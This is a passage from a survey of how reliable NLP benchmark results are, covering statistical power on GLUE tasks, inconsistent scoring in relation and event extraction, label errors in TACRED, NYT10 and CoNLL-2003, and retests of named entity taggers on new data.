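The choice of test data could also reverse a ranking. On random splits, a part-of-speech tagger removed 96.2% of the baseline's errors with a CRF layer and 95.2% without it. On the new sample, the version without the layer was slightly but significantly better, at 93.0% to 92.7%.

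The two papers address different sources of inflation. Random splits can show whether a ranking depends on one division of the data, but not whether the ranking carries over to other text. Much of the drop that Søgaard and colleagues found comes from distribution shift, and in part-of-speech tagging different annotators may also have contributed. They recommend several independent test sets where possible, and deliberately difficult splits otherwise. In a follow-up to the first paper, Szymański and Gorman (2020) combined results from two datasets to estimate the probability that one tagger beats another or that the two are practically equal. Søgaard and colleagues replied that such estimates hold only if the datasets represent the text people will use the tagger on.

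### Tests too small to detect typical gains

Statistical power is the probability that an experiment finds a significant difference when a real one of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%. Suppose two name finders disagree on 2.5% of the names in CoNLL-2003, which gives the difference a standard error of 0.21 points. A real improvement of 0.2 points would then reach significance only about one time in six. When it did reach significance, the measured gain would be at least 0.41 points, about twice the real one. For 80% power, the real improvement would have to be about 0.6 points.

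Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) made this kind of calculation for the GLUE tasks in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*. They estimated how often a new system would agree with the best existing one, and used that to calculate the smallest accuracy gain that a test would detect with 80% power. They then compared this minimum with the average gain in papers that claimed a new state of the art.

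| Task | Test examples | Smallest detectable gain | Average reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 1,725 | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| SST-2 (is a film review positive?) | 1,821 | 1.02 | 0.57 |
| RTE (does one text follow from another?) | 3,000 | 1.23 | 3.89 |
| QQP (do two questions mean the same?) | 390,965 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

On MRPC and SST-2, a typical gain was too small to confirm with the test set. Most of the papers had reported no significance test on it. Card and colleagues estimated that only 46% of the comparisons had adequate power and that about 51% of the reported gains would have been significant. They relied on a statistical model for these estimates because they did not have most systems' individual answers. They suggest enlarging MRPC and SST-2 or no longer using them to compare systems.

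### Error bars in recent practice

Under recent guidance, researchers should report uncertainty alongside the score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives statistical methods for doing this when testing large language models. An author checklist reproduced in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) includes a question on whether the main results come with error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests. Authors should explain how they calculated the error bars, which source of variation these cover, such as the data split or the starting weights, and whether they show the standard deviation or the standard error of the mean. A reader who doesn't know which of the two is shown can easily misjudge a result, because with ten independent runs the standard deviation is about three times the standard error.

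Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 language model benchmarks and found that on nearly half of them the leading models were hard to tell apart. They too call for reporting uncertainty, but they note that reliable estimates of the noise in scores are rarely available. They therefore approximated the noise with a formula that treats a test set of n examples as if it had only √n, so that the largest benchmarks would not dominate. By that rule, the 5,648 names in CoNLL-2003 would count as 75, and the standard error would be 2.9 points instead of 0.34. When they used the full n, the order of the benchmarks changed little, but only 18% stayed in the same saturation category (out of five), so the share of benchmarks that can no longer separate the best models is uncertain.

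Surveys suggest that many papers have not followed such advice. Gorman and Bedrick cite a count of 2017 papers from a leading conference and journal, most of which did not use appropriate significance tests to compare systems. Dodge and colleagues checked 50 random papers from EMNLP 2018, another major conference. Only 10% reported the spread of their scores, and 10% gave the number of settings tried. The 2025 study of SIGIR papers found similar neglect of significance tests in document retrieval.

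## Relation and event extraction: audits of the published scores, 2020 to 2024

Between 2020 and 2024, several groups audited published results in relation and event extraction and found papers that compared scores calculated under different rules, test sets with many wrong labels and, on one dataset, systems tuned on the test data. More training runs and better significance tests would not have fixed much of this. The faults often made gains look larger than they were, but some of them hid real progress.

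### Three rules for scoring a relation

In end-to-end relation extraction, a system must find the entities itself, so evaluators have to decide how much of each entity it must get right. Taillé, Guigue and colleagues (2020), in *Let's Stop Incorrect Comparisons in End-to-end Relation Extraction!*, describe three rules in use. All three require the right type of relation, but they treat the two entities differently:

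- Strict: the system must find exactly the right words for both entities and give both the right type, such as person or organisation.
- Boundaries: the system must find exactly the right words, but the types don't matter.
- Relaxed: the system must give the right type to at least one word of each entity, and it need not find the others.

In the sentence that describes American Airlines as "a unit of AMR", the correct answer is a subsidiary relation between the two organisations. The table shows how the rules treat three possible answers that all have the right relation.

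| Entities in the system's answer | Strict | Boundaries | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Airlines (organisation), AMR (organisation) | Right | Right | Right |
| American Airlines (place), AMR (organisation) | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| American (organisation), AMR (organisation) | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

Any answer that counts under Strict also counts under Boundaries, so the same output can never score lower under Boundaries.

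In 2014, Li and Ji reported F1 scores of 49.5 under the Strict rule and 52.1 under the Boundaries rule for their system on ACE 2005, a collection of English news texts with seven entity types and six relation types. In 2017, Zheng and colleagues reported a Boundaries score of 52.1 for a new system, the same as Li and Ji's, but compared it with the older system's Strict score, which produced an apparent gain of 2.6 points. Luan and colleagues and Wadden and colleagues made the same mistake in 2019, when they compared Boundaries scores of 63.2 and 63.4 with earlier Strict scores.

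To measure the effect of this mistake, Taillé and colleagues built their own extractor and scored its output under both rules. On ACE 2005, one version averaged 59.6 under Strict and 62.9 under Boundaries over five runs. Across all versions, they estimated that the mistake overstates scores by roughly 2.5 to 3 points, or about 5%, which is enough to change a ranking. The 63.4 that Wadden and colleagues reported under Boundaries looks better than the 62.8 that Dixit and Al-Onaizan reported under Strict in the same year. If the Boundaries rule raised the Wadden system's score as much as it raised the Taillé extractor's, the Wadden system's Strict score would be about 60.5, roughly two points below Dixit and Al-Onaizan's.

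On CoNLL04, another news dataset, the same extractor scored 67.8 under Strict and 68.0 under Boundaries, so the choice of rule hardly mattered. CoNLL04 has only four entity types, and each relation connects a fixed pair of them, so a system that gets the relation right will usually get the types right too. On ACE 2005, by contrast, a part-whole relation can connect nine pairs of types.

The mismatched comparisons inflated individual gains, but they did not cause the overall rise. Among Strict scores, the best result on ACE 2005 rose from 49.5 in 2014 to 62.8 in 2019. Systems without a pretrained language model had already reached 59.6 by 2018.

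### Which changes produced the gains

New systems often combined several changes, so it was hard to tell which one had helped. Li and colleagues (2019), for example, turned relation extraction into a series of questions and also used the pretrained model BERT, and their scores do not show how much each change contributed.

Taillé and colleagues ran an ablation on their extractor, removing two recent ideas one at a time to measure the effect of each. When they replaced BERT with an older kind of network and fixed word vectors, the Boundaries score on ACE 2005 fell from 62.9 to 52.8, so pretraining had added about ten points.

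The other idea was span-level recognition, which treats every stretch of up to ten words as a possible entity instead of labelling the text word by word. With BERT, the span-level version scored 59.6 under Strict and the word-by-word version 59.7, so there was no sign of a gain. Span-level recognition can find overlapping entities, but neither test set contained any.

Scores also differ because some groups add the validation set to the training data before the final run, and it is not always clear from papers on ACE 2005 whether they did. In the same experiment, adding it raised the Strict score of the extractor with BERT and span-level recognition from 59.6 to 61.2, a gain that could easily be mistaken for the effect of a better method.

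### Mistakes visible only in the code

Some mismatches were almost impossible to detect from the papers. Sanh and colleagues (2019) described the Strict rule, but their program ignored entity types and checked only the last word of each entity. It also removed every sentence without a relation from the training and test data, which left fewer chances for false positives. Taillé and colleagues found both problems by reading the code. The paper's only hint about the scoring was that it reported a score for a version trained on relations alone, which would be impossible under any standard rule.

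In 2016, Gupta and colleagues changed the CoNLL04 set-up by using the Relaxed rule, dropping one entity type, splitting the data differently and reporting macro F1, which averages the F1 scores of the separate types. The more usual micro F1 pools all answers, so common types count for more. Later papers mixed up the two set-ups. One paper reported using the older split but linked to the newer one.

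Papers report different basic counts for the same dataset. Two papers give 10,573 sentences for ACE 2005, while Taillé and colleagues got 14,521 from a standard preparation program. This difference may matter little, because the numbers of entities and relations nearly matched the original count. But another paper used the same program and reported about 500 fewer relations.

Copying earlier results into each new paper, a practice Lin had praised, helped to spread such errors. Taillé and colleagues found that researchers compared their results with published scores but rarely tried to rerun another group's system. Doing so would have exposed differences in scoring or data.

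### Event extraction and its preprocessing scripts

Event extraction has more parts than relation extraction, so two evaluations can differ in more ways. A system first looks for the trigger, the word that signals an event, and decides the event's type. It then finds the arguments, which are the people, places and things involved, and gives each a role. If a text mentions Elon Musk quitting a job, "quitting" is the trigger and Musk is an argument with the role of person.

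Peng, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *The Devil is in the Details*, collected 116 papers on event extraction published at four leading conferences between 2015 and 2022. About 70% used ACE 2005, whose licence forbids sharing processed copies, so every group has to run a preprocessing script that turns the original files into training and test examples. Three scripts were used repeatedly, and they produce quite different datasets.

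| Script | Share of papers | Triggers | Arguments | Argument roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE-DYGIE | 14% | 5,055 | 6,040 | 22 |
| ACE-OneIE | 19% | 5,311 | 8,055 | 22 |
| ACE-Full | 4% | 5,349 | 9,683 | 35 |
| Unspecified | 63% | – | – | – |

Only ACE-Full keeps expressions of time and value. ACE-DYGIE also leaves out pronouns and multi-word triggers. Nearly all the papers in the last row neither named nor released a script. The rest, 2% of the total, released scripts that no other paper used.

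To measure the effect, Peng and colleagues ran eight systems on data prepared with different scripts and kept all other settings the same. Trigger F1 changed by up to 6.3 points and argument F1 by up to 15.2. The 15.2-point change was a drop for a system called PAIE when ACE-Full replaced ACE-DYGIE. The same switch raised argument F1 by 9.2 points for one older network and lowered it by 3.1 for another. Readers therefore cannot make published scores comparable by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

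Systems also give their answers in different forms. Some label each phrase on a fixed list of candidates, while others can mark any stretch of words. If the correct phrase is "Chief Executive", a system of the second kind that marks "as Chief Executive of" gets one wrong answer. A system that labels "as", "Chief Executive" and "of" as separate candidates gets one right answer and two wrong ones for the same words. Peng and colleagues converted all outputs to the same form, discarding phrases that did not exactly match a candidate. This changed argument F1 by between −2.6 and +2.3 points.

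### Correct triggers and triggers found by a system

In practice, a system has to find arguments for the triggers it has detected, including false ones. But according to Peng and colleagues, about 95% of the papers that dealt only with arguments gave their systems the correct triggers. This makes the task much easier and can produce a gain that disappears in practical use. With correct triggers, DMBERT had an F1 of 67.2 for arguments and BERT+CRF had 64.3. With detected triggers, they scored 47.2 and 47.1.

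The table compares published argument F1 scores with two sets of reruns by Peng and colleagues. The first set follows each system's original evaluation as closely as possible. The second uses ACE-Full, a single output format and detected triggers for every system. The original papers on the two CRF systems did not report argument F1.

| System | Published | Rerun, original evaluation | Rerun, common evaluation |
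|---|---|---|---|
| DMCNN (2015) | 53.5 | 43.2 | 43.2 |
| DMBERT (2019) | 57.2 | 54.8 | 54.8 |
| BiLSTM+CRF (2020) | – | 29.4 | 36.9 |
| BERT+CRF (2020) | – | 42.5 | 48.6 |
| EEQA (2020) | 53.1 | 47.4 | 36.4 |
| CLEVE (2021) | 61.1 | 61.0 | 61.0 |
| Text2Event (2021) | 53.8 | 50.8 | 50.0 |
| PAIE (2022) | 72.7 | 71.8 | 52.7 |

PAIE's published score is 11.6 points higher than CLEVE's, but PAIE scores 8.3 points lower when both are evaluated the same way. PAIE's published result used correct triggers and a different script, so it did not show that PAIE was better at the full task.

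Neither the script nor the form of output explains the ten-point drop for DMCNN, because its score was already 43.2 in the rerun under the original evaluation. Perhaps the rerun was missing some detail of the original system, or the 2015 data differed in a way that nobody recorded. Measured progress from DMCNN to CLEVE is 7.6 points by the published figures but 17.8 points by the reruns.

### TextEE's reruns of 14 systems

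For *TextEE*, Huang, Hsu and colleagues (2023) reran 14 newer approaches on 16 datasets. They prepared the data the same way for every system, split each dataset into training, validation and test sets in five ways, and averaged the results. Systems that classify words or phrases all used one pretrained language model, and systems that generate text all used another, so a newer system could not win simply by using a newer language model of the same kind.

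No approach clearly led in event detection, the task of finding triggers and their event types. On ACE 2005, the highest F1 was 71.3, for DyGIE++, which dates from 2019 and was the oldest of the ten systems compared. Two systems published in 2023, TagPrime and CEDAR, scored 69.9 and 62.6. DyGIE++ led the two next-best systems by only 0.2 points, and it also learned from entity and relation labels, which TagPrime and CEDAR did not use. Even so, four years of new methods had not produced a better event detector on this dataset. Huang and colleagues suggest that some of the improvements reported in earlier papers may have come from the choice of dataset, split or preprocessing.

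Argument extraction had improved. Given the correct triggers, DyGIE++ scored 61.5 on ACE 2005, EEQA (2020) 71.4, PAIE (2022) 74.0 and the better version of TagPrime (2023) 77.8. TagPrime and PAIE also scored well on most of the other datasets. These gains held when the systems were compared using a common script, five splits and the same language models, although they concern the easier task, in which the correct triggers are supplied.

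High scores on ACE 2005 did not always carry over to other kinds of text. When systems had to find the triggers themselves, AMR-IE had the highest F1 for arguments on ACE 2005, at 60.6. On MLEE, a dataset of biomedical texts, it scored 15.2, while TagPrime scored 65.2.

Huang and colleagues also found that the usual scoring rule checked an argument's words, role and event type, but not whether the system had attached it to the right trigger. If a text describes two attacks, a system could assign a victim of the first to the second and still get credit. On CASIE, a cybersecurity dataset, the system OneIE had an F1 of 54.2 under the usual rule, and DyGIE++ had 36.4. When the rule also required the right trigger, OneIE fell to 22.1, below DyGIE++ at 29.5.

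### Wrong labels in TACRED

Crowd workers labeled the relation dataset TACRED. Its creators checked 300 examples and judged 93.3% of them correct. By 2020 the best systems had an F1 of about 71.5, and it was unclear whether the remaining errors came from the systems or the labels.

In *TACRED Revisited*, Alt, Gabryszak and Hennig (2020) trained 49 models and selected the validation and test examples that at least half of the models got wrong. Annotators with training in linguistics then relabeled these examples, changing 960 of the 1,923 selected from the test set. In one typical error, a sentence reported a man's arrest at Havana airport, but crowd workers had labeled Havana as his place of residence. The revised labels raised the models' average F1 from 62.1 to 70.1.

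This rise of eight points probably overstates the effect of label errors. The annotators worked mainly on examples that most models had got wrong, where a new label could turn many wrong answers into right ones but few right answers into wrong ones. They also changed 38 labels in a control group of 427 easy examples. Models get credit for repeating wrong labels on easy examples, so correcting these errors throughout the test set would lower scores. The annotators also saw the models' predictions among the suggested labels, though they were not told where each suggestion came from.

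Alt and colleagues then compared four systems that they had not used to select the examples. In the last column, an example counts for more if more of the 49 models got it wrong.

| System | Original labels | Revised labels | Revised labels, weighted by difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| KnowBERT | 71.5 | 79.3 | 58.7 |
| SpanBERT | 70.8 | 78.0 | 61.9 |
| TRE | 67.4 | 75.3 | 48.8 |
| CNN | 59.5 | 66.5 | 34.8 |

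The four systems kept their order under the new labels, and KnowBERT's lead over the CNN, an older type of network, grew slightly from 12.0 to 12.8 points. SpanBERT overtook KnowBERT only with the weighting. Among the 49 models, some with similar scores swapped places. One pair went from 66.7 and 66.1 to about 74.0 and 74.3, but gaps this small would be doubtful under any labels.

### Re-TACRED and the progress that wrong labels hid

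In *Re-TACRED*, Stoica, Platanios and Poczos (2021) had crowdworkers label the whole dataset again, including the training data. Workers had to pass a test for each group of relations, and one in five sentences was a hidden check with a known answer. The new labels differed from the old ones in 23.9% of sentences.

Stoica and colleagues describe all of these old labels as incorrect, but some changed because the definitions had changed. For example, in a sentence that mentions Holly and "her" jewelry, "Holly" and "her" refer to the same person. Re-TACRED counts this as an identity relation, whereas the original guidelines were ambiguous and the old labels inconsistent. Such sentences make up nearly a tenth of TACRED. The team also merged relations that were hard to tell apart and extended the "headquarters" relations to any office or branch. They removed about 14,800 sentences, most because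 the marked words covered only part of a name or were otherwise ambiguous, and some because the text was not in English.

They tested three systems on the old and new datasets. The last two columns show a narrower comparison, limited to relations whose definitions did not change. For this comparison, they trained the systems on the old training labels and changed only the test set.

| System | TACRED | Re-TACRED | Unchanged relations, old test set | Unchanged relations, new test set |
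|---|---|---|---|---|
| PA-LSTM (2017) | 66.2 | 79.4 | 72.3 | 74.8 |
| C-GCN (2018) | 66.3 | 80.3 | 72.6 | 74.8 |
| SpanBERT (2020) | 69.7 | 85.3 | 75.0 | 78.9 |

F1 rose by 13 to 16 points on the full datasets but by only 2 to 4 in the narrower comparison, so most of the increase came from new definitions and better training labels rather than from corrections to the test answers. The team also removed sentences from the test set, so even the narrower comparison does not isolate the effect of label errors.

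SpanBERT remained the best system in both comparisons, and its lead over PA-LSTM grew from 3.5 points on TACRED to 5.9 on Re-TACRED. In the narrower comparison, its lead grew from 2.7 to 4.1 points. Wrong labels had lowered the scores of all three systems and made the progress between them look smaller than it was.

The errors did distort some of the more detailed conclusions. PA-LSTM scored ten points higher than C-GCN on TACRED for relations between two people, such as parent and child, but C-GCN scored one point higher on Re-TACRED.

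### Automatic labels and test-tuning on NYT10

NYT10 has a different kind of label error because its creators labeled it automatically, using distant supervision. A program takes a fact from a database, such as "Steve Jobs founded Apple", and gives the label "founder" to every *New York Times* sentence that mentions both names. "Steve Jobs left Apple in 1985" would also get this label. If the database lacks a fact, even a sentence that clearly states it gets the label "no relation". The method provides hundreds of thousands of training examples with little effort, but it also produced the test labels.

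Gao, Han and colleagues (2021) point out in *Manual Evaluation Matters* that NYT10 had no public validation set and that some groups tuned their systems directly on the test set. They did not measure how much this raised the published scores. In controlled experiments on other datasets, tuning on the test set raised scores by up to a few points and could change a ranking when only one of the systems being compared was tuned this way. NYT10 may be similarly vulnerable, since its 172,448 test sentences contain only 1,950 facts that a system can find.

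Gao and colleagues set aside a validation set, removed duplicate sentences and relabeled part of the test set by hand. They chose every test sentence with an automatically assigned relation and the 5,000 "no relation" sentences that a BERT model scored as most likely to express one. Four people judged each sentence without seeing the automatic labels. The automatic labels were wrong for 53% of the entity pairs in these sentences. That figure applies only to the relabeled sentences, which exclude most of the "no relation" sentences in the test set.

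The human labels changed several conclusions. The table gives the micro F1 of six systems that extract facts about pairs of entities. Both columns report F1 at the confidence threshold that scored highest on the test data, so every system's figures are slightly tuned to the test data in the same way.

| System | Automatic labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| CNN | 31.8 | 51.6 |
| BGWA | 37.4 | 54.0 |
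| PCNN with attention | 39.1 | 56.5 |
| RL-DSRE | 39.5 | 55.9 |
| RESIDE | 40.5 | 43.3 |
| BERT | 51.6 | 62.9 |

Of the five systems without BERT, RESIDE scored highest on the automatic labels and lowest on the human ones, where it was more than eight points below the simple CNN. Gao and colleagues suspect that RESIDE relied too much on the types of the entities. For example, a system might learn that a person and a city usually have the relation "place of birth", regardless of the sentence. Such guesses score well on the automatic test labels because those labels contain the same kind of mistake as the training labels. PCNN and RL-DSRE also swapped places, but the gaps were 0.4 and 0.6 points, so this could easily be chance.

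BERT remained the best system, but its lead over PCNN fell from 12.5 to 6.4 points. The two columns cover different selections of sentences, so Gao and colleagues also scored both systems with automatic and human labels on the same sentences. Among the answers each system was most confident about, BERT did considerably better than PCNN by the automatic labels but significantly worse by the human ones. Many of BERT's errors were facts that the database listed but the text did not support. From a sentence about a story that Arthur Schnitzler set in Vienna, it concluded that he was born there, which is true but not stated in the sentence.

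An earlier study, *Towards Accurate and Consistent Evaluation* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2020), had found smaller reversals. Its annotators judged that 5,202 of 9,955 sentences expressed their automatic labels. In the most common set-up, the best two of four systems had macro F1 scores of 45.3 and 44.3 on the automatic labels. On the human labels they scored 39.5 and 41.8, so they swapped places, while the other two stayed third and fourth. Zhu and colleagues also found many repetitions between the original training and test data, which can reward a system for remembering sentences from training.

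### How researchers use and score these datasets now

Scores on all three datasets now depend on which version a paper uses. Licensing rules prevent the groups behind the two TACRED revisions from distributing the sentences, so they publish patches that users apply to their own copy. SpanBERT has an F1 of 70.8 on the original test set, 78.0 on the version by Alt and colleagues and 85.3 on Re-TACRED. A paper that took its baseline from one version and its new score from another could report a gain of 7 to 15 points without any improvement in the model. The two human-labeled test sets for NYT10 also differ, with 25 relation types in one and 22 in the other, counting "no relation" in each.

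For relation extraction on ACE 2005, Taillé and colleagues recommend that every paper report the Strict score, with the Boundaries score optional. They also ask for the number of sentences, entities and relations, so that readers can tell when two groups used different data. For event extraction, Peng and colleagues recommend ACE-Full because it keeps the most annotations. Their software, OmniEvent, includes preprocessing scripts and a set of detected triggers, which lets groups working only on arguments also test under realistic conditions. TextEE's script stores the exact position of every word, because different versions of the same text-processing package can split sentences differently.

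Huang and colleagues tested five large language models from the GPT-3.5 period on 250 documents from each dataset. With 16 examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5 had an average F1 of 12.3 for event detection, against 69.5 for OneIE. These models are several generations old, so the figures don't show what current ones can do. But the form of the answer still matters more with large language models, because evaluators have to match any answer written as free text to the passage. If the answer is "Twitter" and the name occurs twice, the scoring program needs a rule for which occurrence to score. Peng and colleagues match such answers to the text in order of appearance, but another group could reasonably choose a different rule and get a different F1.

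## Named entity recognition on CoNLL-2003: the record and the retests, 2003 to 2026

CoNLL-2003 consists of articles from the news agency Reuters, in which annotators marked persons, organisations, locations and a miscellaneous class that includes nationalities and sports events. The training and validation articles date from August 1996 and the test articles from December. More than 2,300 papers had cited the dataset by 2020, according to *Identifying Incorrect Labels in the CoNLL-2003 Corpus* (Reiss, Xu and colleagues, 2020). Its test set has been reused more than most, and several groups have checked the resulting scores with new articles, new splits and new labels.

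### The record from 88.8 to 94.60

The dataset comes from a 2003 competition with 16 entries, the best of which had an F1 of 88.8. The table lists the best scores since then. Scores marked "rerun" are averages over five runs by later groups, and the rest are published scores. The reruns for 2018 and 2019 come from *CrossWeigh* (Wang, Shang and colleagues, 2019), and those for 2020 come from *Do CoNLL-2003 Named Entity Taggers Still Work Well in 2023?* (Liu and Ritter, 2022).

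| Year | System | What was new | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Florian and colleagues | A combination of several classifiers | 88.8 |
| 2009 | Lin and Wu | Phrase clusters from a huge private text collection | 90.90 |
| 2014 | Lexicon-infused embeddings | Word vectors from public text and lists of names | 90.90 |
| 2016 | Ma and Hovy | A neural network that reads both letters and words | 91.21 |
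| 2018 | ELMo | A pretrained language model that works on words | 92.28 (rerun) |
| 2018 | Flair | A pretrained language model that works on letters | 92.87 (rerun) |
| 2019 | Pooled Flair | A memory of the contexts in which each word has appeared | 93.14 (rerun) |
| 2019 | Pooled Flair with CrossWeigh | Less weight on training sentences with suspect labels | 93.43 |
| 2020 | LUKE | Pretraining on entities as well as words | 94.25 (rerun) |
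| 2021 | ACE (not the dataset) | An automatic search for the best mix of pretrained models | 94.60 |

Two changes account for much of the rise. The first was learning from large amounts of unlabelled text. Clusters and word vectors group words that occur in similar contexts, so a system can treat an unfamiliar football club like the clubs in its training data. This added about two points by 2009. *Lexicon Infused Phrase Embeddings for Named Entity Resolution* (2014) then matched the record without private data. The second was pretraining, which gives a word a different representation in each sentence. In the five-run comparison by Wang and colleagues, ELMo averaged 92.28, compared with 90.64 for the network it extends.

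The record hardly moved between these two changes. Ma and Hovy's published score was only 0.31 points above the 2009 score, and Reimers and Gurevych's reruns never reached Ma and Hovy's figure. Pooled Flair, CrossWeigh and ACE each added about 0.3 points, roughly the standard error of a score on this test set. Reiss and colleagues found 43 results from 2016 to 2019 on the record-tracking website Papers with Code and described them as improvements. If each had set a new record, the average gain would have been about 0.06 points, or three names.

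### A new test set from December 2020

Liu and Ritter checked whether the rise carried over to new text. Almost all the original test articles appeared between 5 and 7 December 1996, so they collected Reuters articles from the same dates in 2020. They split the text into words with the original program and drew articles at random until they had as much text as the original test set, about 46,500 words and punctuation marks. They labelled the names themselves in the style of the original, and mixed in old test articles to check how closely they followed it. Their labels for the old articles agreed with the original labels at an F1 of 95.46. On articles they had both labelled, they agreed with each other at an F1 of 96.23.

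The new test set has 4,007 names and the old one 5,648. Most of the difference comes from tables of sports results and similar lists, which make up 71 of the old set's 231 articles and contain nearly half of its names. One such article gives the betting odds for a match between Real Madrid and Barcelona and has 59 names. Leaving out the tables did not affect the results.

Liu and Ritter trained 21 systems on the old training data, chose their settings on the old validation data and averaged the scores over five seeds. The table lists 11 of the systems, and its last column shows how many places each one rose or fell in the ranking of all 21.

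| System | 1996 test set | 2020 test set | Relative change | Places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford tagger (2005) | 88.28 | 76.58 | −13.3% | 0 |
| Lample and colleagues (2016) | 91.00 | 72.57 | −20.3% | −7 |
| Ma and Hovy (2016) | 90.25 | 84.37 | −6.5% | −1 |
| ELMo | 92.36 | 87.08 | −5.7% | −7 |
| Flair | 92.46 | 87.31 | −5.6% | −7 |
| Pooled Flair | 93.15 | 88.82 | −4.7% | −6 |
| BERT, large | 91.77 | 89.93 | −2.0% | +3 |
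| T5, large | 91.93 | 91.39 | −0.6% | +11 |
| RoBERTa, large | 92.71 | 93.30 | +0.6% | +3 |
| News-RoBERTa | 91.81 | 92.78 | +1.1% | +5 |
| LUKE | 94.25 | 95.29 | +1.1% | 0 |

In a linear fit across all 21 systems, each point gained on the old test set corresponded to a gain of 2.7 points on the new one. Adaptive overfitting would have produced a slope below 1, so Liu and Ritter found no sign of it. Their result is consistent with the retests of image classifiers and SQuAD systems.

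A few very low scores make the slope steeper. The two networks from 2016 have similar designs, yet one lost 18 points and the other lost six. Liu and Ritter trained the older neural networks with various public programs, and faults in those programs may explain part of this difference. Without the four systems that fell furthest, the slope is still about 1.8.

Among systems near the record, where most of the competition took place, the old score barely predicted which system would do better on news from 2020. Pooled Flair was 1.3 points ahead of News-RoBERTa on the old test set and 4.0 points behind it on the new one. Eleven of the 21 systems scored between 91.5 and 93.2 on the old test set, and a line through those eleven has a slope of only about 0.2.

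### Better methods or more recent text

The newer systems also had the advantage of more recent pretraining text when tested on the 2020 articles. ELMo and Flair were trained on news published between about 2007 and 2011, while RoBERTa's pretraining text included news from 2016 to 2019, which mentioned many of the politicians and companies in the 2020 articles. This advantage could hide overfitting. Suppose years of tuning have inflated a newer system's score on the old test set by one point, but recent pretraining text adds four points to its score on the 2020 articles. The system will then seem to have improved more on the new test set than on the old one.

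Liu and Ritter measured this advantage by pretraining ELMo and Flair again, with the same methods, on a billion words of news from 2016 to 2019.

| System | 1996 test set: older text | 1996 test set: recent text | 2020 test set: older text | 2020 test set: recent text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo | 92.36 | 92.11 | 87.08 | 90.79 |
| Flair | 92.46 | 90.91 | 87.31 | 88.46 |
| Pooled Flair | 93.15 | 92.98 | 88.82 | 89.73 |

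With recent text, ELMo gained 3.7 points on the 2020 articles, which put it ahead of BERT-large and closed about 60% of its gap to RoBERTa-large. For Flair, the same change closed only about a fifth of the gap. The 2.7 points therefore overstate how much the methods improved, by an amount that varies between systems.

A similar experiment with RoBERTa found a much smaller effect. Liu and Ritter continued the model's pretraining separately on news from each year from 2007 to 2019. The 2007 version scored 92.85 on the 2020 articles and the 2019 version scored 93.25, a difference about as large as the variation between seeds. However, every version started from a model that had already learned from text up to 2019, and adding older news could not remove the influence of that recent text.

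Some improvements also appear when the pretraining text stays the same, so more recent text cannot explain them. The largest of four versions of T5 scored 3.7 points higher than the smallest on the old test set and 6.9 points higher on the new one. For ALBERT, a more compact relative of BERT, the gains were 2.2 and 3.4 points. These gains are weaker evidence about overfitting, since making a model larger does not depend on feedback from this test set.

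A better comparison for that purpose is among the four taggers that use pretrained networks of the ELMo and Flair type, all trained on the same news collection. Their slope is about 1.2, and Pooled Flair's lead over Flair grew from 0.7 points on the old test set to 1.5 on the new one. Four systems are too few for a firm estimate, but their results show no sign that the gains shrank.

### The resampled split

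For their second check, Liu and Ritter removed the difference in time. They pooled all the original articles, randomly divided them into new training, validation and test sets of the same sizes, and retrained 17 of the systems. If researchers had fitted their designs to the articles in the old test set, the systems should do worse on the new one, but 15 of the 17 did better, by up to 3%.

The higher scores are weaker evidence than they look. Liu and Ritter had the resources for only one new split and acknowledged that it might have been an easy one. Reiss and colleagues had already found a reason to expect this, because models in their experiments scored roughly 5% higher on random splits of CoNLL-2003. They attributed the difference to the articles' dates. In the standard split, systems train on articles from August and are tested on articles from December, but a random split includes training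 articles from the same days as the test articles. This advantage could hide a small amount of overfitting.

An easier split raises the scores of old and new systems alike, so the gains between systems are more informative than the scores. A line through the 17 pairs of averages has a slope of about 1.1, or about 0.9 without SciBERT, a model for scientific text that scored far below the others. Gains on the old test set therefore carried over almost in full to other articles from 1996, where recent pretraining text gave no system an advantage. Small gains were again unreliable. RoBERTa-large led Lample and colleagues' network by 1.7 points on the old split and trailed it by 0.2 on the new one.

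### Wrong labels and what late gains can mean

Reiss and colleagues came across errors in the dataset while looking for names that all 16 systems from 2003 had missed. They wanted to see whether newer systems could find those names, but in about a third of the examples they looked at, the label was wrong.

They then searched the whole dataset for labels that conflicted with the shared answer of many systems. Besides the 2003 entries, they used two sets of 17 models, which they kept weak because a very good model would have learned to reproduce the labels. The search flagged 3,182 of the 35,089 labels. The team read these and found that 850 were wrong, as were 470 others nearby, for a total of 1,320. The test set had 421 of them, or 7.5% of its labels. A system with an F1 of 93 makes about 400 errors on that test set, so the labels contained about as many mistakes as the best systems' answers.

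Wang and colleagues had five annotators check the test set, with two checking each sentence. They corrected 186 of the 3,453 sentences, or 5.4%. The original annotators had labelled China as a person in the headline "SOCCER - JAPAN GET LUCKY WIN, CHINA IN SURPRISE DEFEAT". They had also labelled "Nats", the short name of a New Zealand political party, as a person.

A system that gave the right answer everywhere would lose credit for all 421 wrong labels and score only about 92.5. Leaving out the labels that are wrong because the dataset's software split words or sentences in the wrong place reduces the count to 348, and the same system would score about 93.8. The record has been above that since 2020. Systems can score this high only by repeating some of the annotators' mistakes. In fixtures such as "ANAHEIM AT BUFFALO", for example, the annotators labelled the second team as a location throughout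 the dataset. Rueda, Álvarez Mellado and Lignos (2024), in *CoNLL#*, mention 41 such cases. If all of them are in the test set, repeating this mistake is worth 0.7 points, more than most of the late records gained.

In Liu and Ritter's relabelling, two specialists who tried to follow the original style reached 95.46, less than a point above the record of 94.60. A system can exceed the specialists' score because it can learn the annotators' habits from thousands of examples. A late gain of 0.3 points may therefore come from finding more names, from learning more of those habits or from chance, and the F1 score does not show which.

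### CleanCoNLL, CoNLL# and two datasets called CoNLL++

Rücker and Akbik (2023), in *CleanCoNLL*, started from the version by Reiss and colleagues and corrected all three parts of the dataset. They linked names to Wikipedia pages, which made many mistakes easy to see. William Hill, for example, was originally labeled a person, but the link leads to a betting company. They then repeatedly held out the sentences containing a certain group of names, trained a tagger on the rest, and reviewed by hand every case where the tagger's label differed from the existing one. In total, 7.0% of all labels and 9.4% of those in the test set differ from the original.

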